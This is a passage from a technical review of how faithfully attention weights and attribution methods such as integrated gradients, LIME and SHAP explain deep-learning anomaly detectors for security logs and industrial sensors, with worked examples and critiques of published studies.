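Here πₖ is the weight of model k, βₖ holds its coefficients and εₖ is random noise. A constraint called the *fused lasso* limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring inputs can differ:

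Σᵢ |βₖ,ᵢ − βₖ,ᵢ₋₁| ≤ S

Adjacent failed logons easily satisfy the constraint with a coefficient of 4 each. A harmless event between two failed logons would probably also get a high score, because a small S pulls its coefficient towards theirs. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions start in compiled code, and reported that it had much higher fidelity than existing methods.

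| Method | Needs the model's parameters | Model runs for a window of 20 events | Score of each failed logon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 64 steps | Yes | 64 forward, 64 backward | 4 |
| LRP | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Occlusion | No | 21 forward | 0 |
| LIME, 500 copies | No | 500 forward | 4 |
| SHAP | No | As many as the developer samples | 4 |
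| LEMNA, 500 copies | No | 500 forward | 4 |

If a heatmap highlighted the two failed logons, a developer who checked it only against gradients or single removals would wrongly reject it. Jain and Wallace used both measures, so repeated evidence may explain some of the disagreement they found between those measures and attention. Learned combinations of attention weights, such as AT2, have a related limit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 adds up separate effects and cannot represent interactions between inputs.

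Attention sometimes agrees fairly well with integrated gradients. On film-review sentences, Mohankumar and colleagues found an average Pearson correlation of 0.62 between the two in an ordinary LSTM and 0.79 in their Diversity LSTM. They first converted the attributions into shares that sum to 1, which discards the direction of each effect.

### Six methods on four security classifiers

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. It did not include attention or occlusion, so its results don't show how attention ranks against the other methods, but they help a developer choose which method to compare with attention.

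They rebuilt four published systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware and Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, both with simple feedforward networks. DAMD is a convolutional network that processes the bytecode of Android apps. VulDeePecker, the most relevant to logs, is an LSTM that classifies 50-token snippets of C and C++ code as vulnerable or not. Its dataset has 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable, and the rebuilt version reached an F1 of 0.819.

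Warnecke and colleagues judged the explanations by six criteria:

- *Descriptive accuracy* measures how much of the score for the original class remains after the tester removes the top-ranked inputs. They report the area under the curve as more inputs disappear, so lower is better. The idea is close to comprehensiveness.
- *Sparsity* measures how many inputs get a relevance near zero, since an analyst can inspect only a few. Higher is better.
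- *Completeness* requires a usable explanation for every possible input.
- *Stability* measures how many of the top-ranked inputs stay the same when the method runs again on the same input.
- *Efficiency* requires explanations fast enough not to hold up an analyst.
- *Robustness* requires that an attacker cannot alter an input so that the explanation no longer matches the prediction.

The table gives their measurements for VulDeePecker.

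| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top 10 between runs | Seconds per input, without a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.000 | 0.00076 |
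| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 | 5.0 |

LIME and integrated gradients had practically equal descriptive accuracy, but more than half of LIME's top ten tokens changed from one run to the next. An analyst who reopened an alert might therefore see a different explanation. The times for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA exclude creating the altered copies and running the network on them, so LIME actually takes longer than 0.03 seconds.

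LEMNA did much worse than LIME, although Guo and colleagues designed it with recurrent networks in mind. It gave high relevance to a large share of the tokens, which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to the fused lasso. They set its limit, S, to 0.001 for sequences, which is so strict that neighbouring tokens get almost the same coefficient. A looser limit might have worked better.

If plain gradients often miss the tokens that a recurrent network relies on, as their poor result suggests, then disagreement between gradients and attention is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. Integrated gradients would be a better standard, at least for networks like VulDeePecker.

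LIME, SHAP and LEMNA fail the completeness criterion because they need altered copies of the input that the classifier assigns to the other class. Warnecke and colleagues counted the inputs for which at least 5% of the copies changed class. In VulDeePecker, 99.8% of vulnerable snippets and 90.5% of harmless ones met this condition. In DAMD, 94.8% of malicious apps met it but only 5.9% of benign ones. Removing parts of an app easily makes an attack look harmless but seldom does the reverse, so these methods are better at explaining why a classifier raised an alert than why it did not. The imbalance might be smaller with an anomaly detector, because missing events can make a normal window look unusual.

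None of the methods is robust against manipulation. Published attacks can change a gradient-based explanation without changing the prediction, and an attack on LIME and SHAP exploits how easily a program can recognise the altered copies of an input that these methods test. Such attacks are harder on logs and code, though it is unclear how much harder, because an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount as they can a pixel.

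Averaged over the four systems, integrated gradients had the best descriptive accuracy (0.431, where lower is better), followed by LRP (0.454) and LIME (0.582). Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for developers with access to the network's parameters, and LIME for those without. They say integrated gradients and LRP both take less than 50 milliseconds, but their measurements for integrated gradients average 300. Someone without access to the parameters could also train a substitute network on the detector's outputs and apply LRP to that. Explanations from substitutes shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original's for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+.

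For VulDeePecker, the explanations highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equality signs. Warnecke and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had overfitted its training data, not that the explanations were wrong. The high attention weight on commas in the detector by Brown and colleagues could also be a sign of overfitting.

All four systems learned from labelled examples of both classes, so the ranking may not carry over to detectors that learn only normal behaviour. *DeepAID* (2021) describes an explanation method for such detectors. The method optimises each explanation under constraints specific to security data, and was evaluated on three types of security detector.

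### A blank input can be an anomaly

Integrated gradients often uses a vector of zeros as its baseline. In a photograph that is a black image, which contains nothing to recognise. In sensor data, zero can be an alarming reading. Take again the pump whose detector rebuilds every pressure reading as 7.2, so that the anomaly score is

f(x) = (x − 7.2)²

A reading of 9.4 scores 4.84, but a reading of 0 scores 51.84. With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the reading 4.84 − 51.84 = −47. An analyst would conclude that a pressure of 9.4 made the pump look *more* normal, which is true only in comparison with a stopped pump. With 7.2 as the baseline, the attribution is +4.84, the whole score. Gradient times input has a similar problem, although it has no explicit baseline. The gradient at 9.4 is 4.4, so the attribution is 4.4 × 9.4 = 41.4, more than eight times the score.

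In a log, a zero vector represents the absence of a token, and a detector trained on complete lines may score a blank line as highly unusual. A safer baseline is a recent window of the same length and format that the detector scored as normal. Many windows usually meet these criteria, and the choice among them affects the attribution. For the U66 logon, the attribution goes to C17693 if the baseline is U66 logging on from a familiar computer, but to U66 if the baseline is another user's routine logon from C17693. Both attributions can be correct, because the unusual thing may be the combination of user and computer. A developer should therefore use several baselines and tell the analyst what they were.

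Even with a normal baseline, the path from one token's vector to another's passes through points that correspond to no token, such as the one halfway between Success and Fail. The detector was not trained on such points, so its gradients there may be partly accidental. The result is therefore worth confirming by replacing real events with other real events.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, take their replacements from the detector itself. They worked with ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, and trained a reconstruction detector on 4,327 recordings of normal operation. To test an explanation, they replace the highlighted parts of a recording with the detector's reconstruction of them, run the detector on the result, and compute

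faithfulness = max(1 − new reconstruction error / original reconstruction error, 0)

The score is 0.75 if the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02 (invented figures) and 0 if it stays at 0.08. In the pump example, replacing 9.4 with 7.2 removes the error and gives a score of 1. Setting the reading to zero instead would raise the error more than tenfold.

Elrashid and colleagues compared six explanations: the map of reconstruction errors, plain gradients, two variants that average gradients over altered inputs, integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM, which works from a late convolutional layer. Their detector contains transformer layers, but they did not test its attention weights. The error map was the most faithful when it highlighted only the top few percent of the recording, and Grad-CAM did worst overall. A version of the detector trained to restore hidden patches had more faithful explanations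 but detected anomalies slightly less well (mean AUC of 0.864 against 0.885, with large variation between runs).

The error map has an advantage in this test because it highlights the places with the largest errors, which the test then replaces with the detector's own output before measuring the error again. The error is almost certain to fall sharply unless the detector rebuilds its own output badly. The test is a fairer check of the other methods, and would be of attention too. Elrashid and colleagues also report a version that replaces only segments that overlap with experts' labels, which mixes plausibility into a measure of faithfulness. The version that replaces single time frames does not use the labels.

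The idea can be adapted to logs. A masked detector can predict a likely event for any position, and the developer can replace the suspicious event with it. The developer still needs to check the replacement, because the detector may reproduce the anomaly.

### When an attack has several parts

Removing one token can leave enough of an attack to keep the score high. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026), in *X-WAD*, raise this objection to HTTP2vec, an earlier detector for web requests that removes tokens one at a time and scores the altered request. For example, an attacker may request `../../etc/passwd` to read a server's list of accounts. The string is still suspicious without one of its dots, so the dot appears not to matter, and the same may be true of every other token in the string. Removing a token can also break the request's format and introduce a new anomaly.

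X-WAD colours each token according to its surprisal instead of removing tokens. The anomaly score is the average surprisal, so the colours show exactly which tokens raised it, with almost no extra computation. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin trained two transformers on normal requests from a public dataset, and the models missed 24.0% and 14.8% of attacks. The colours showed that both models assigned low surprisal to obvious attack strings, and Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin found the same strings in training requests labelled normal. They judged 13.8% of the dataset to be mislabelled, corrected the labels and retrained the models, which then missed 3.0% and 2.1% of attacks. Part of that improvement may come from the test labels, which they corrected using the same patterns.

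Surprisal scores the unexpected token, not the context, so it cannot directly confirm or refute an attention display. A developer can connect the two by using a method such as integrated gradients to attribute the most surprising token's surprisal to the context.

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin also criticise SHAP for needing many model runs, and they cite earlier papers that question its reliability, particularly for anomaly detection, where sensitivity to altered inputs may not reflect the model's reasoning. They did not run SHAP, so *X-WAD* adds no evidence on this point. SHAP removes tokens in groups, which makes it less vulnerable than HTTP2vec to strings that survive a single deletion, but it also creates many more broken requests.

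Events that form a chain cause the opposite problem. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, explain alerts from KAIROS, a detector that reads a *provenance graph*, in which the nodes are processes, files and network addresses and each link is an event. KAIROS predicts the type of each event and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score. One of the explainers in PROVEX, GNNExplainer, learns which links it can hide without changing the prediction. In an attack on a test machine, a web server started a command shell, which wrote a file and contacted an outside address. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed links one at a time:

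| Removed link | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | −78% | No |
| Shell writes file | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts outside address | −41% | No |
| Low-ranked link, writing to a log | −3% | Yes |
| Low-ranked link, scheduled task | −1% | Yes |

The first three changes add up to 171%. The detector apparently responded to the events in combination, so removing any one of them also reduced the effect of the others. Removing events one at a time can therefore understate their total effect when they duplicate each other and overstate it when they depend on each other. Removing events in groups is more accurate in both cases.

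Dhanuka and Rastogi report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15 for the links selected by GNNExplainer. They describe sufficiency in two opposite ways, but their formula is the usual one, in which a low value is good. The results are encouraging, but they come from one attack on one machine, without a comparison with randomly chosen links. Explaining a single event took one to five seconds. They also observed that a slight change in the starting point of this kind of explainer could change which links were selected, especially when the graph contained redundant paths.

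*NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) did include random controls in its tests on ordinary logs. Its detector turns each log message into a plain sentence, averages the sentences' vectors over a session, and classifies the result with decision trees. TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees, scores the components of the averaged vector, and a further step spreads those scores over the sentences. Removing the top-ranked sentences from correctly detected anomalies lowered the anomaly probability by an average of 55% on BGL and almost 100% on HDFS.

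In the reverse test, which adds sentences, the top-ranked sentence beat a random one by only 0.029 on BGL and 0.072 on HDFS. These differences were statistically reliable but small, so the value of the ranking depends greatly on the test. The step from vector components to sentences is also approximate, and Ndichu and colleagues present the result as a ranking, not as true Shapley values. Their detector has no attention layer over events and ignores event order. Their results therefore show that erasure tests are practical on HDFS and BGL, but not how attention would score on them.

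### Occlusion and attention on images

*Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) is the closest study to the missing comparison, but it uses photographs. It examines Clef-flash, a model that answers a question about an image, such as whether a product has a defect, with a probability instead of text. Lee divided each photograph into 64 blocks and replaced one block at a time with the matching block from a similar photograph of a normal product. Lee then measured how much the decision depended on that block by the drop in the model's preference for "true" over "false".

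The decision depended on the defects. Replacing every block that contained part of a defect reversed 76.2% of detections, while replacing the same number of other blocks reversed 3.4%. But attention in the small network that makes the decision had a rank correlation of only −0.016 with the drops. Attention in the large model beneath it marked the defects well, scoring 0.863 on a scale where chance is 0.5, but its correlation with the drops was only 0.030. That attention was plausible, in that it matched what people had marked, but it was little help in identifying which blocks the decision depended on.

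The near-zero correlations look worse than they are, because irrelevant blocks add noise, just as irrelevant events do in a long log. The drops themselves located the defects only moderately well (0.630). Lee provided better evidence in another experiment by hiding the whole image from the decision network's attention layers. No decision changed, because the information reached the network by another route.

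Lee also tried different replacements on 150 photographs. Maps made with blocks from normal photographs located defects with a score of 0.632. An average of normal images scored 0.568, blurring scored 0.524, and filling the gap from its surroundings scored 0.514, which is hardly better than chance. Whether occlusion finds anything therefore depends largely on the replacement. Occlusion was also slow, taking about 40 seconds per image compared with 0.6 seconds for the decision alone. These numbers come from one model and may not hold for logs, which consist of discrete events and may be far less redundant than photographs.

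### Checking the attention display for one log alert

No known study directly compares attention with gradients or erasure scores on HDFS, BGL or the Los Alamos logs. In *Walk the Talk*, the closest study, He and colleagues deleted the event with the highest attention weight in log detectors, but they did not compare it with the top event from another attribution method. Developers therefore have to run the comparison on their own detector. The following procedure combines the methods above.

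1. Choose the output to explain. For a forecasting detector, this is the surprisal of the most unexpected token in the flagged event. For a classifier, use the score before its conversion to a probability, because a probability near 1 hardly moves even when the evidence changes a lot.
2. Record the attention weights that the analyst sees, including how the display combines layers and heads. Some fast implementations of attention never store the weights, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, so the program may have to recompute them.
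3. Collect about five normal windows with the same length and format, from the same user or computer if possible. Keep the flagged event fixed and swap in each normal context. If the score remains above the alert threshold, that context is not a suitable baseline.
4. Run integrated gradients from each baseline and keep the signs. The attributions should sum to the difference between the two scores. If they do not, use more steps.
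5. Replace the events with the most attention by normal events, first one at a time and then together. Do the same for the events with the highest attributions, for all copies of a repeated event, and for equally many random events.
6. Compare the changes in the score. The display passes if replacing its top events lowers the score far more than replacing random events does, and about as much as replacing the top events from integrated gradients.

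Suppose a detector reads 20 earlier events and gives the U66 logon a score of 9.2, above the alert threshold of 6. With a normal context the score is 1.1, so the attributions should sum to the difference, 8.1. The figures below are invented.

| Context event | Attention weight | Integrated gradients | Change in score when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat message | 0.45 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Successful logon the day before | 0.20 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
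| Failed logon | 0.15 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Another failed logon | 0.12 | +3.9 | −0.2 |
| The other 16 events together | 0.08 | +1.3 | −0.9 |

Replacing the two events with the most attention raises the score to 10.1, so the attention display fails the check. Replacing events one at a time would not have found the cause either, because replacing one failed logon barely changes the score while the other remains. Integrated gradients identifies the pair, and replacing both lowers the score to 1.8, well below the threshold. If replacing random pairs changes the score by only 0.3 on average, the developer can be fairly confident that the alert depended on the failed logons.

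With five baselines and 64 steps, this takes 320 forward and backward passes, plus a few hundred runs for the replacements. That is practical for a single alert but not for every event in a log. If the developer cannot access the detector's parameters, LIME can replace integrated gradients in step 4, as long as its results are similar across several runs.

When integrated gradients and replacement disagree, the developer should give more weight to replacement if the substituted events are realistic, because it then shows what the detector does with inputs it could actually receive. There is no accepted cut-off for passing the check, and the result for one alert is weak evidence about the next. A developer who wants to keep the attention display should repeat the check on a sample of each type of alert and report how often the display fails for each type.

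## What if the detector decides from the attention weights themselves?

Most detectors compute an anomaly score and display the attention weights next to it. A few compute the verdict from the weights, so changing the weights can change the verdict. Their developers can argue, without any erasure test, that an explanation based on the weights is faithful *by construction*. The argument holds for the steps in the detector's formula, but not for other claims that analysts may read into the weights, such as why an event is malicious or which valve caused a fault.

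### How DeepCASE groups security events

A self-signed certificate is often harmless alone but suspicious after certain other events. van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues (2022), in *DeepCASE*, describe a system that groups security events by their context, so that an operator in a SOC can judge a whole group at once. It takes events from the organisation's existing detectors and works as follows:

1. For each event, the system collects up to 10 preceding events from the same device, none more than a day older. It fills any gaps with a "no context" marker.
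2. A GRU compresses these context events into one vector, from which further layers compute an attention weight for each context event.
3. The last layers predict the type of the current event from the weighted context events.
4. The system checks whether the network gave the event that actually occurred a probability of at least 0.2. If not, it adjusts the weights, and if that fails too it passes the event to an operator.
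5. The system adds up the attention weights for each event type and clusters sequences with similar totals.
6. An operator inspects about 10 sequences from each cluster and labels the cluster. New sequences that match it get the same label automatically.

The network represents each context event as a vector xᵢ with a 1 for its type and 0 everywhere else. The output of the attention layer is therefore the list of totals itself:

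Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ = (total weight on type 1, total weight on type 2, …)

The last layers read only this list, and the clustering compares the same list. For two sequences with totals aₖ and bₖ, the distance is

distance = Σₖ |aₖ − bₖ|

and the system links sequences that are no more than 0.1 apart. One of the sequences that van Ede and colleagues print has these totals:

| Type of context event | Number of events | Total attention weight | Total with equal weights |
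|---|---|---|---|
| Beaconing (regular contact with an outside address) | 3 | 0.967 | 0.3 |
| Login to a cryptocurrency mining pool | 4 | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| BitTorrent | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| FlyStudio | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| BitCoinMiner | 1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The distance between this sequence and one whose context is all beaconing is 0.07, so the two can share a cluster. With equal weights, the distance would be 1.4.

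The adjustment in step 4, which van Ede and colleagues call an *attention query*, addresses the problem that a forecasting detector's attention weights cannot depend on the event it failed to predict. The system freezes the last layers and changes the attention weights in 100 small steps to make the actual event as probable as possible. This raised the share of events that passed the confidence check from 86.11% to 92.21%. The adjusted weights depend on the event, but the network did not compute them from the context. They show how the network would have had to weight the context to expect the event, so for a truly surprising event, the operator sees the weights that make it look least surprising.

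### How much work it saved

van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million events that 20 organisations had collected over five months. The data came from Lastline, a security company that employed three of them during the research. Each event already had a risk level, from "info" to "attack", which stood in for the operator's judgement.

In the first month, the system sorted 94.46% of 2 million events into 1,642 clusters. An operator who inspected 10 events per cluster, plus every event that fitted no cluster, would have had 93.64% fewer events to inspect. The table covers the following months, when the system could reuse the labels.

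| Method | Events covered | Reduction in workload | Covered events whose risk it underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE, with new clusters for an operator to label | 91.27% | 90.53% | under 0.01% |
| DeepCASE, automatic matches only | 86.72% | 86.72% | under 0.01% |
| Same clustering with equal weights, automatic matches only | 80.59% | 80.59% | 0.01% |
| Showing repeated events once a day | 100% | 87.83% | 1.34% |
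| AlienVault's expert rules | 36.97% | 30.97% | 0.16% |

The automatic labels matched the recorded risk level for 91.47% of events. Only 47 of about 6.1 million labels understated the risk, and the other errors overstated it. One of those 47 was for the first detection of a backdoor called Bladabindi on a machine with no earlier events. The "no context" marker must have received all the weight there, so the weights highlighted no event.

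van Ede and colleagues conclude that attention roughly halves the operator's workload compared with equal weights. This comparison is too generous, because the 90.53% includes a further round of clustering and labelling that they did not give the equal-weights version. If only automatic matches count, DeepCASE leaves 13.28% of events and equal weights leave 19.41%, a saving of about a third. In the first month, equal weights even reduced the workload slightly more (95.69%), probably because that version has no confidence check that sends uncertain events to the operator. They also did better on HDFS, where they matched 98.82% of sequences automatically against 96.43% for DeepCASE, although HDFS has no risk levels to show whether those matches were good.

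### Joining a cluster, predicting an event and being malicious

The one thing the weights fully explain is why a sequence joined a cluster. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic and find that the beaconing sequence is 0.07 away from an all-beaconing context, and that different weights would have moved it. No erasure test is needed, because the distance formula uses only the attention totals.

The weights don't necessarily explain why the network predicted the event. The last layers multiply each total by learned coefficients, which can be large, small or negative. Ignoring the nonlinear steps, suppose the coefficients for the predicted event are an invented 0.1 for beaconing and 10 for mining-pool logins. Beaconing then contributes 0.967 × 0.1 = 0.10 and the logins contribute 0.019 × 10 = 0.19. The logins matter about twice as much to the prediction, though the display would hardly show them.

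van Ede and colleagues discuss the dispute about attention as explanation and take the main objection to be that weights in networks such as BERT apply to complex combinations of inputs. They reply that their weights multiply each event directly. This is a good answer to the problem of mixing, and their last layers have no route around attention either. But it leaves the size and sign of each event's effect open, and the GRU still reads the whole context to set the weights. They add that the weights allow accurate matching and filtering of sequences, which is evidence that the weights are useful for clustering, not that they correctly explain predictions.

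One of their experiments is close to a test of faithfulness. To imitate an attacker who hides among unrelated events, they injected random events into the contexts of risky events. The share of sequences the system could not handle rose only from 19.92% to 21.22% when they altered one of the ten context events, but to 35.55% when they altered five. If they had also replaced the highest-weighted events and compared the effects, the experiment would have shown whether the predictions depended on those events more than on others.

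The weights explain even less about why a cluster counts as malicious. The network learns only to predict the next event and never receives a risk level. An event such as a regular heartbeat message can be an excellent predictor and have nothing to do with an attack. The label comes from an operator, who reads whole sequences and may base the decision on an event that received almost no attention weight.

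This could go wrong with the beaconing sequence. An operator might label its cluster malicious because of the mining software, which has a total weight of about 0.02. A machine whose context contains only beaconing, perhaps from a program checking for updates, could then join the cluster and inherit the label. The display would correctly show that beaconing put the machine there, but the operator's reason for the label would not apply to it.

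Sequences with similar weights can still differ in risk. In the first month, 238 of the 1,642 clusters contained more than one risk level, and these clusters held a third of the clustered sequences. Most of them mixed only neighbouring levels, such as "info" and "low", which makes the problem less serious. A SOC could reduce it further by storing the operator's reason with each label and showing that reason whenever a new sequence inherits the label.

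### Scoring the shape of attention

Detectors for sensor data can use attention more directly in the score. *Anomaly Transformer* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the weights that each moment in a series gives to the other moments. It starts from the observation that anomalies are rare, so an anomalous moment can hardly form meaningful associations with the whole series. Such a moment associates more easily with the moments next to it, according to the survey *Transformers in Time Series* (2022).

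The detector therefore compares each moment's attention weights with a *prior*, a bell curve that favours nearby moments. The difference between the two is the *association discrepancy*. A small discrepancy means that attention is concentrated on nearby moments, which suggests that the moment may be anomalous. Training pushes the weights and the prior against each other to make the discrepancies of normal and anomalous moments easier to tell apart.

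The final score is a product of this discrepancy and the reconstruction error, according to *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024). *POST* (2026), which describes a later detector, adds that the score can rise either because the error grows or because the discrepancy shrinks. A simplified version is

score = reconstruction error × e^(−discrepancy)

Suppose two moments both have a reconstruction error of 2.0 but discrepancies of 2.0 and 0.5 (invented figures). Their scores are 0.27 and 1.21. Because the reconstruction errors are equal, the whole difference in scores comes from the attention pattern.

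That much is true by construction, and a developer can report it for every alert. But the discrepancy describes the shape of the whole set of weights, and a high weight on one moment does not mean that moment caused the alert. Since the score rises when attention is local, a heatmap for a high-scoring moment will tend to highlight its neighbours whatever happened in them. To find out whether the neighbouring readings mattered, a developer has to replace them with normal ones and recompute both factors of the score. The developer also needs to check on each new plant that anomalies lead to more local attention, because a normal process with a short memory might produce the same pattern.

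### Attention between sensors

In a water-treatment plant, opening a valve changes pressures and flows elsewhere, so a detector can learn which sensors help to predict which others. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, learn a vector for each sensor and connect each sensor to the ones with the most similar vectors. An attention layer then takes a weighted combination of the sensor's own recent readings and those of its neighbours, and the network forecasts the next reading of every sensor. The score for sensor i compares its forecast error with its usual errors:

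aᵢ = (|reading − forecast| − median error) / interquartile range of errors

The plant's score is the largest aᵢ, which the detector then averages over neighbouring times. Suppose a pressure sensor has an error of 2.2, a median of 0.2 and a range of 0.4, while a level sensor has an error of 6, a median of 5 and a range of 2. Their scores are 5.0 and 0.5, so the pressure sensor sets the plant's score. This part of the explanation holds by construction. An operator can also compare the forecast with the reading to see how the sensor deviated.

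Deng and Hooi also offer the attention weights as part of the explanation, but these affect the score only through the forecast and, as in other forecasting detectors, do not depend on the new reading. In Deng and Hooi's equations, the last layers combine the vectors of *all* sensors before they forecast any reading, so the forecast for the pressure sensor can depend on a sensor it is not connected to in the graph. A claim that a neighbour explains the deviation needs a replacement test.

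In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) go further and use attention to look for causes. Their detector covers sensors, controllers and network addresses, and they apply it to data from SWaT, including a 2015 collection with 41 staged attacks. One attention layer works over time and a second works between these parts, with each part keeping only its six strongest neighbours. The last layers treat each part separately, so one sensor's readings can affect the reconstruction of another only through the attention between them, unlike in the earlier detector.

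The score is the average reconstruction error over all parts, so each part's share of the score is exact. The alert can depend on something slightly different, because one of the two alert rules that Koistinen and colleagues use reacts to a sudden *rise* in the score:

rise = max(0, current score − previous score)

If one sensor's error stays at 5.0 between two windows while another's goes from 0.2 to 2.2, the average rises from 2.6 to 3.6. The second sensor caused the whole rise, although the first still has the larger error. An explanation of such an alert should compare the two windows, which requires more than a single set of errors or attention weights.

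When the detector finds an anomaly, the program draws the strongest attention connections that start or end at an anomalous part. Koistinen and colleagues say these connections support the inspection of "potential causal pathways". But because the program omits every connection that does not touch the anomaly, almost any result will look like a pathway. Even random weights would produce lines to and from the affected sensors.

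A connection that the detector depends on need not be a physical cause. If one pump fills two tanks, the level in the first tank predicts the level in the second, and the attention weight between them may be high. Draining the first tank would leave the second unchanged. Koistinen and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of another detector, PCGAT, that weights learned from data need not match the causes in a plant. Replacing one sensor's readings in the data tests whether the detector depends on them, but testing for a physical cause requires knowledge of the plant or an experiment on it, such as closing a valve.

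### Ranking faults by change in attention

Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, acknowledge that attention may not faithfully explain a prediction. They argue that a *change* in attention can still reveal which influence between sensors a fault has disturbed. Their method, XS2C, uses the forecasting network of Deng and Hooi and detects anomalies by forecast error. After a fault begins, it trains a copy of the network further on the faulty data and compares the average weights on each connection:

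change = |average weight after further training − average weight before|

XS2C then lists possible diagnoses. Each is a smallest set of connections that, if disturbed, would account for all the sensors with abnormal readings. The method ranks these sets by the average change of their connections. The weights therefore determine the order of the diagnoses by construction, but not which sensors are abnormal or which sets are possible.

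The ranking worked well in a simulated chemical plant when the fault was in the reactor's cooling-water valve. The top diagnosis was the connection from cooling-water flow to reactor temperature, with a change of 0.34, and the next two candidates had changes of 0.15 each. The result was less clear for a disturbance in the plant's feed. The top three diagnoses shared two connections, with changes of 0.82 and 0.14, and differed only in a third, which changed by 0.04, 0.02 or 0.01. Their average changes were therefore nearly tied at 0.333, 0.327 and 0.323. Ozgunay and colleagues point out that the top diagnosis includes a connection from a feed sensor that earlier research had linked to this fault, but that connection changed by only 0.04.

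Softmax adds another problem, because a change in one weight forces changes in the others. Suppose a sensor gives three neighbours weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a fault reduces the first to 0.1. If the other two scores going into the softmax stay the same, their weights rise to 0.54 and 0.36. These increases of 0.24 and 0.16 are as large as some of the changes XS2C reports, although the fault did not involve those connections.

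Further training can also move the weights for no physical reason. A developer could measure this by training a copy on another stretch of normal data and recording how much each weight changes. Only changes well above that level should count as signs of a fault. Ozgunay and colleagues report no such comparison and leave the method's sensitivity to random variation in training for future work. Their evidence is three case studies, including one attack on SWaT, in which they judged whether the diagnoses made physical sense. That is a reasonable check on a diagnosis, but it doesn't show why the weights changed.

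### Predicting the query

Some faults leave every sensor within its normal range. A car's steering and sideways acceleration may both look ordinary, for instance, while the car no longer responds to the steering. A flexible network may reconstruct both signals well and miss the fault. In *Surprised by Attention* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026), the authors describe AxonAD, which looks for such faults in the queries of an attention layer. One part of the detector predicts each query from earlier data, and a slowly updated copy of the network computes the actual query. The mismatch is

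mismatch = average of (1 − cosine between predicted and actual query)

over all heads and the last ten time steps. The detector puts the mismatch and the reconstruction error on a common scale, using their median and spread in normal data, and adds them:

score = standardised reconstruction error + standardised mismatch

Unlike the weights in a forecasting detector, the mismatch depends on the data the detector is scoring. An alert's score is also the exact sum of its two parts. For example, a score of 6.5 might consist of 6.0 from the mismatch and 0.5 from the other part. A developer can divide the mismatch further by head and time step.

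On 19 channels of vehicle data, AxonAD reached an average precision-recall area of 0.285, where 1 is perfect, against 0.128 for the next best detector. When Özer and colleagues removed parts of the score on 20 public series, the area fell from 0.558 to 0.511 without the mismatch and to 0.413 without the reconstruction error. Combining the two beat using the better one alone in only 8 of those series, so the benefit varies a good deal.

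Two queries can differ without changing the attention weights. If every key has 0 as its second component, the queries (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical weights, although the mismatch between them is 0.29. The weights can also change without any query mismatch if the keys change. Özer and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.677 between the size of the query deviation and the resulting shift in attention. This correlation is fairly strong, but it holds for the series they tested and is not guaranteed by the design. Adding the shift in attention to the score did not improve detection, and training the detector to predict attention weights instead of queries made detection worse.

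An engineer also cannot tell from the mismatch which signals have stopped following their usual relationship. AxonAD combines all the channels at each time step into one vector before it computes a query, and its attention weights connect time steps, not channels. The mismatch can therefore account for almost all of an alert without any indication that steering is involved. To find the channels, a developer could replace them with normal data one at a time and in pairs, and measure how far the mismatch falls. Testing pairs matters because each signal may look normal on its own.

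## Do the highlighted events match what analysts consider relevant?

An operator who reviews a DeepCASE cluster can see which context events received the most attention weight, but might consider other events more relevant. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, compared DeepCASE's weights with an expert's judgement, which they say nobody had done before. The weights matched the expert's judgement well on about half of the alerts compared and hardly at all on many others. There is much less evidence on whether highlights improve analysts' decisions. One large experiment, which used written explanations instead of attention, suggests that a convincing but wrong explanation can lead analysts to miss attacks.

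### Comparing the weights with an expert's scores

The data came from a SOC that monitors the network of an educational institution, including people's personal devices. Over about five weeks of 2022, its intrusion detection rules raised about 24.5 million alerts on roughly 1,300 machines. None of these alerts related to a security incident, so Teuwen and colleagues replayed the traffic of ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts.

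An expert from the SOC scored each event in the context of these incident alerts from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the alert. The expert saw only the alert messages that DeepCASE receives. An analyst can normally look at the traffic as well, so the scores are informed guesses.

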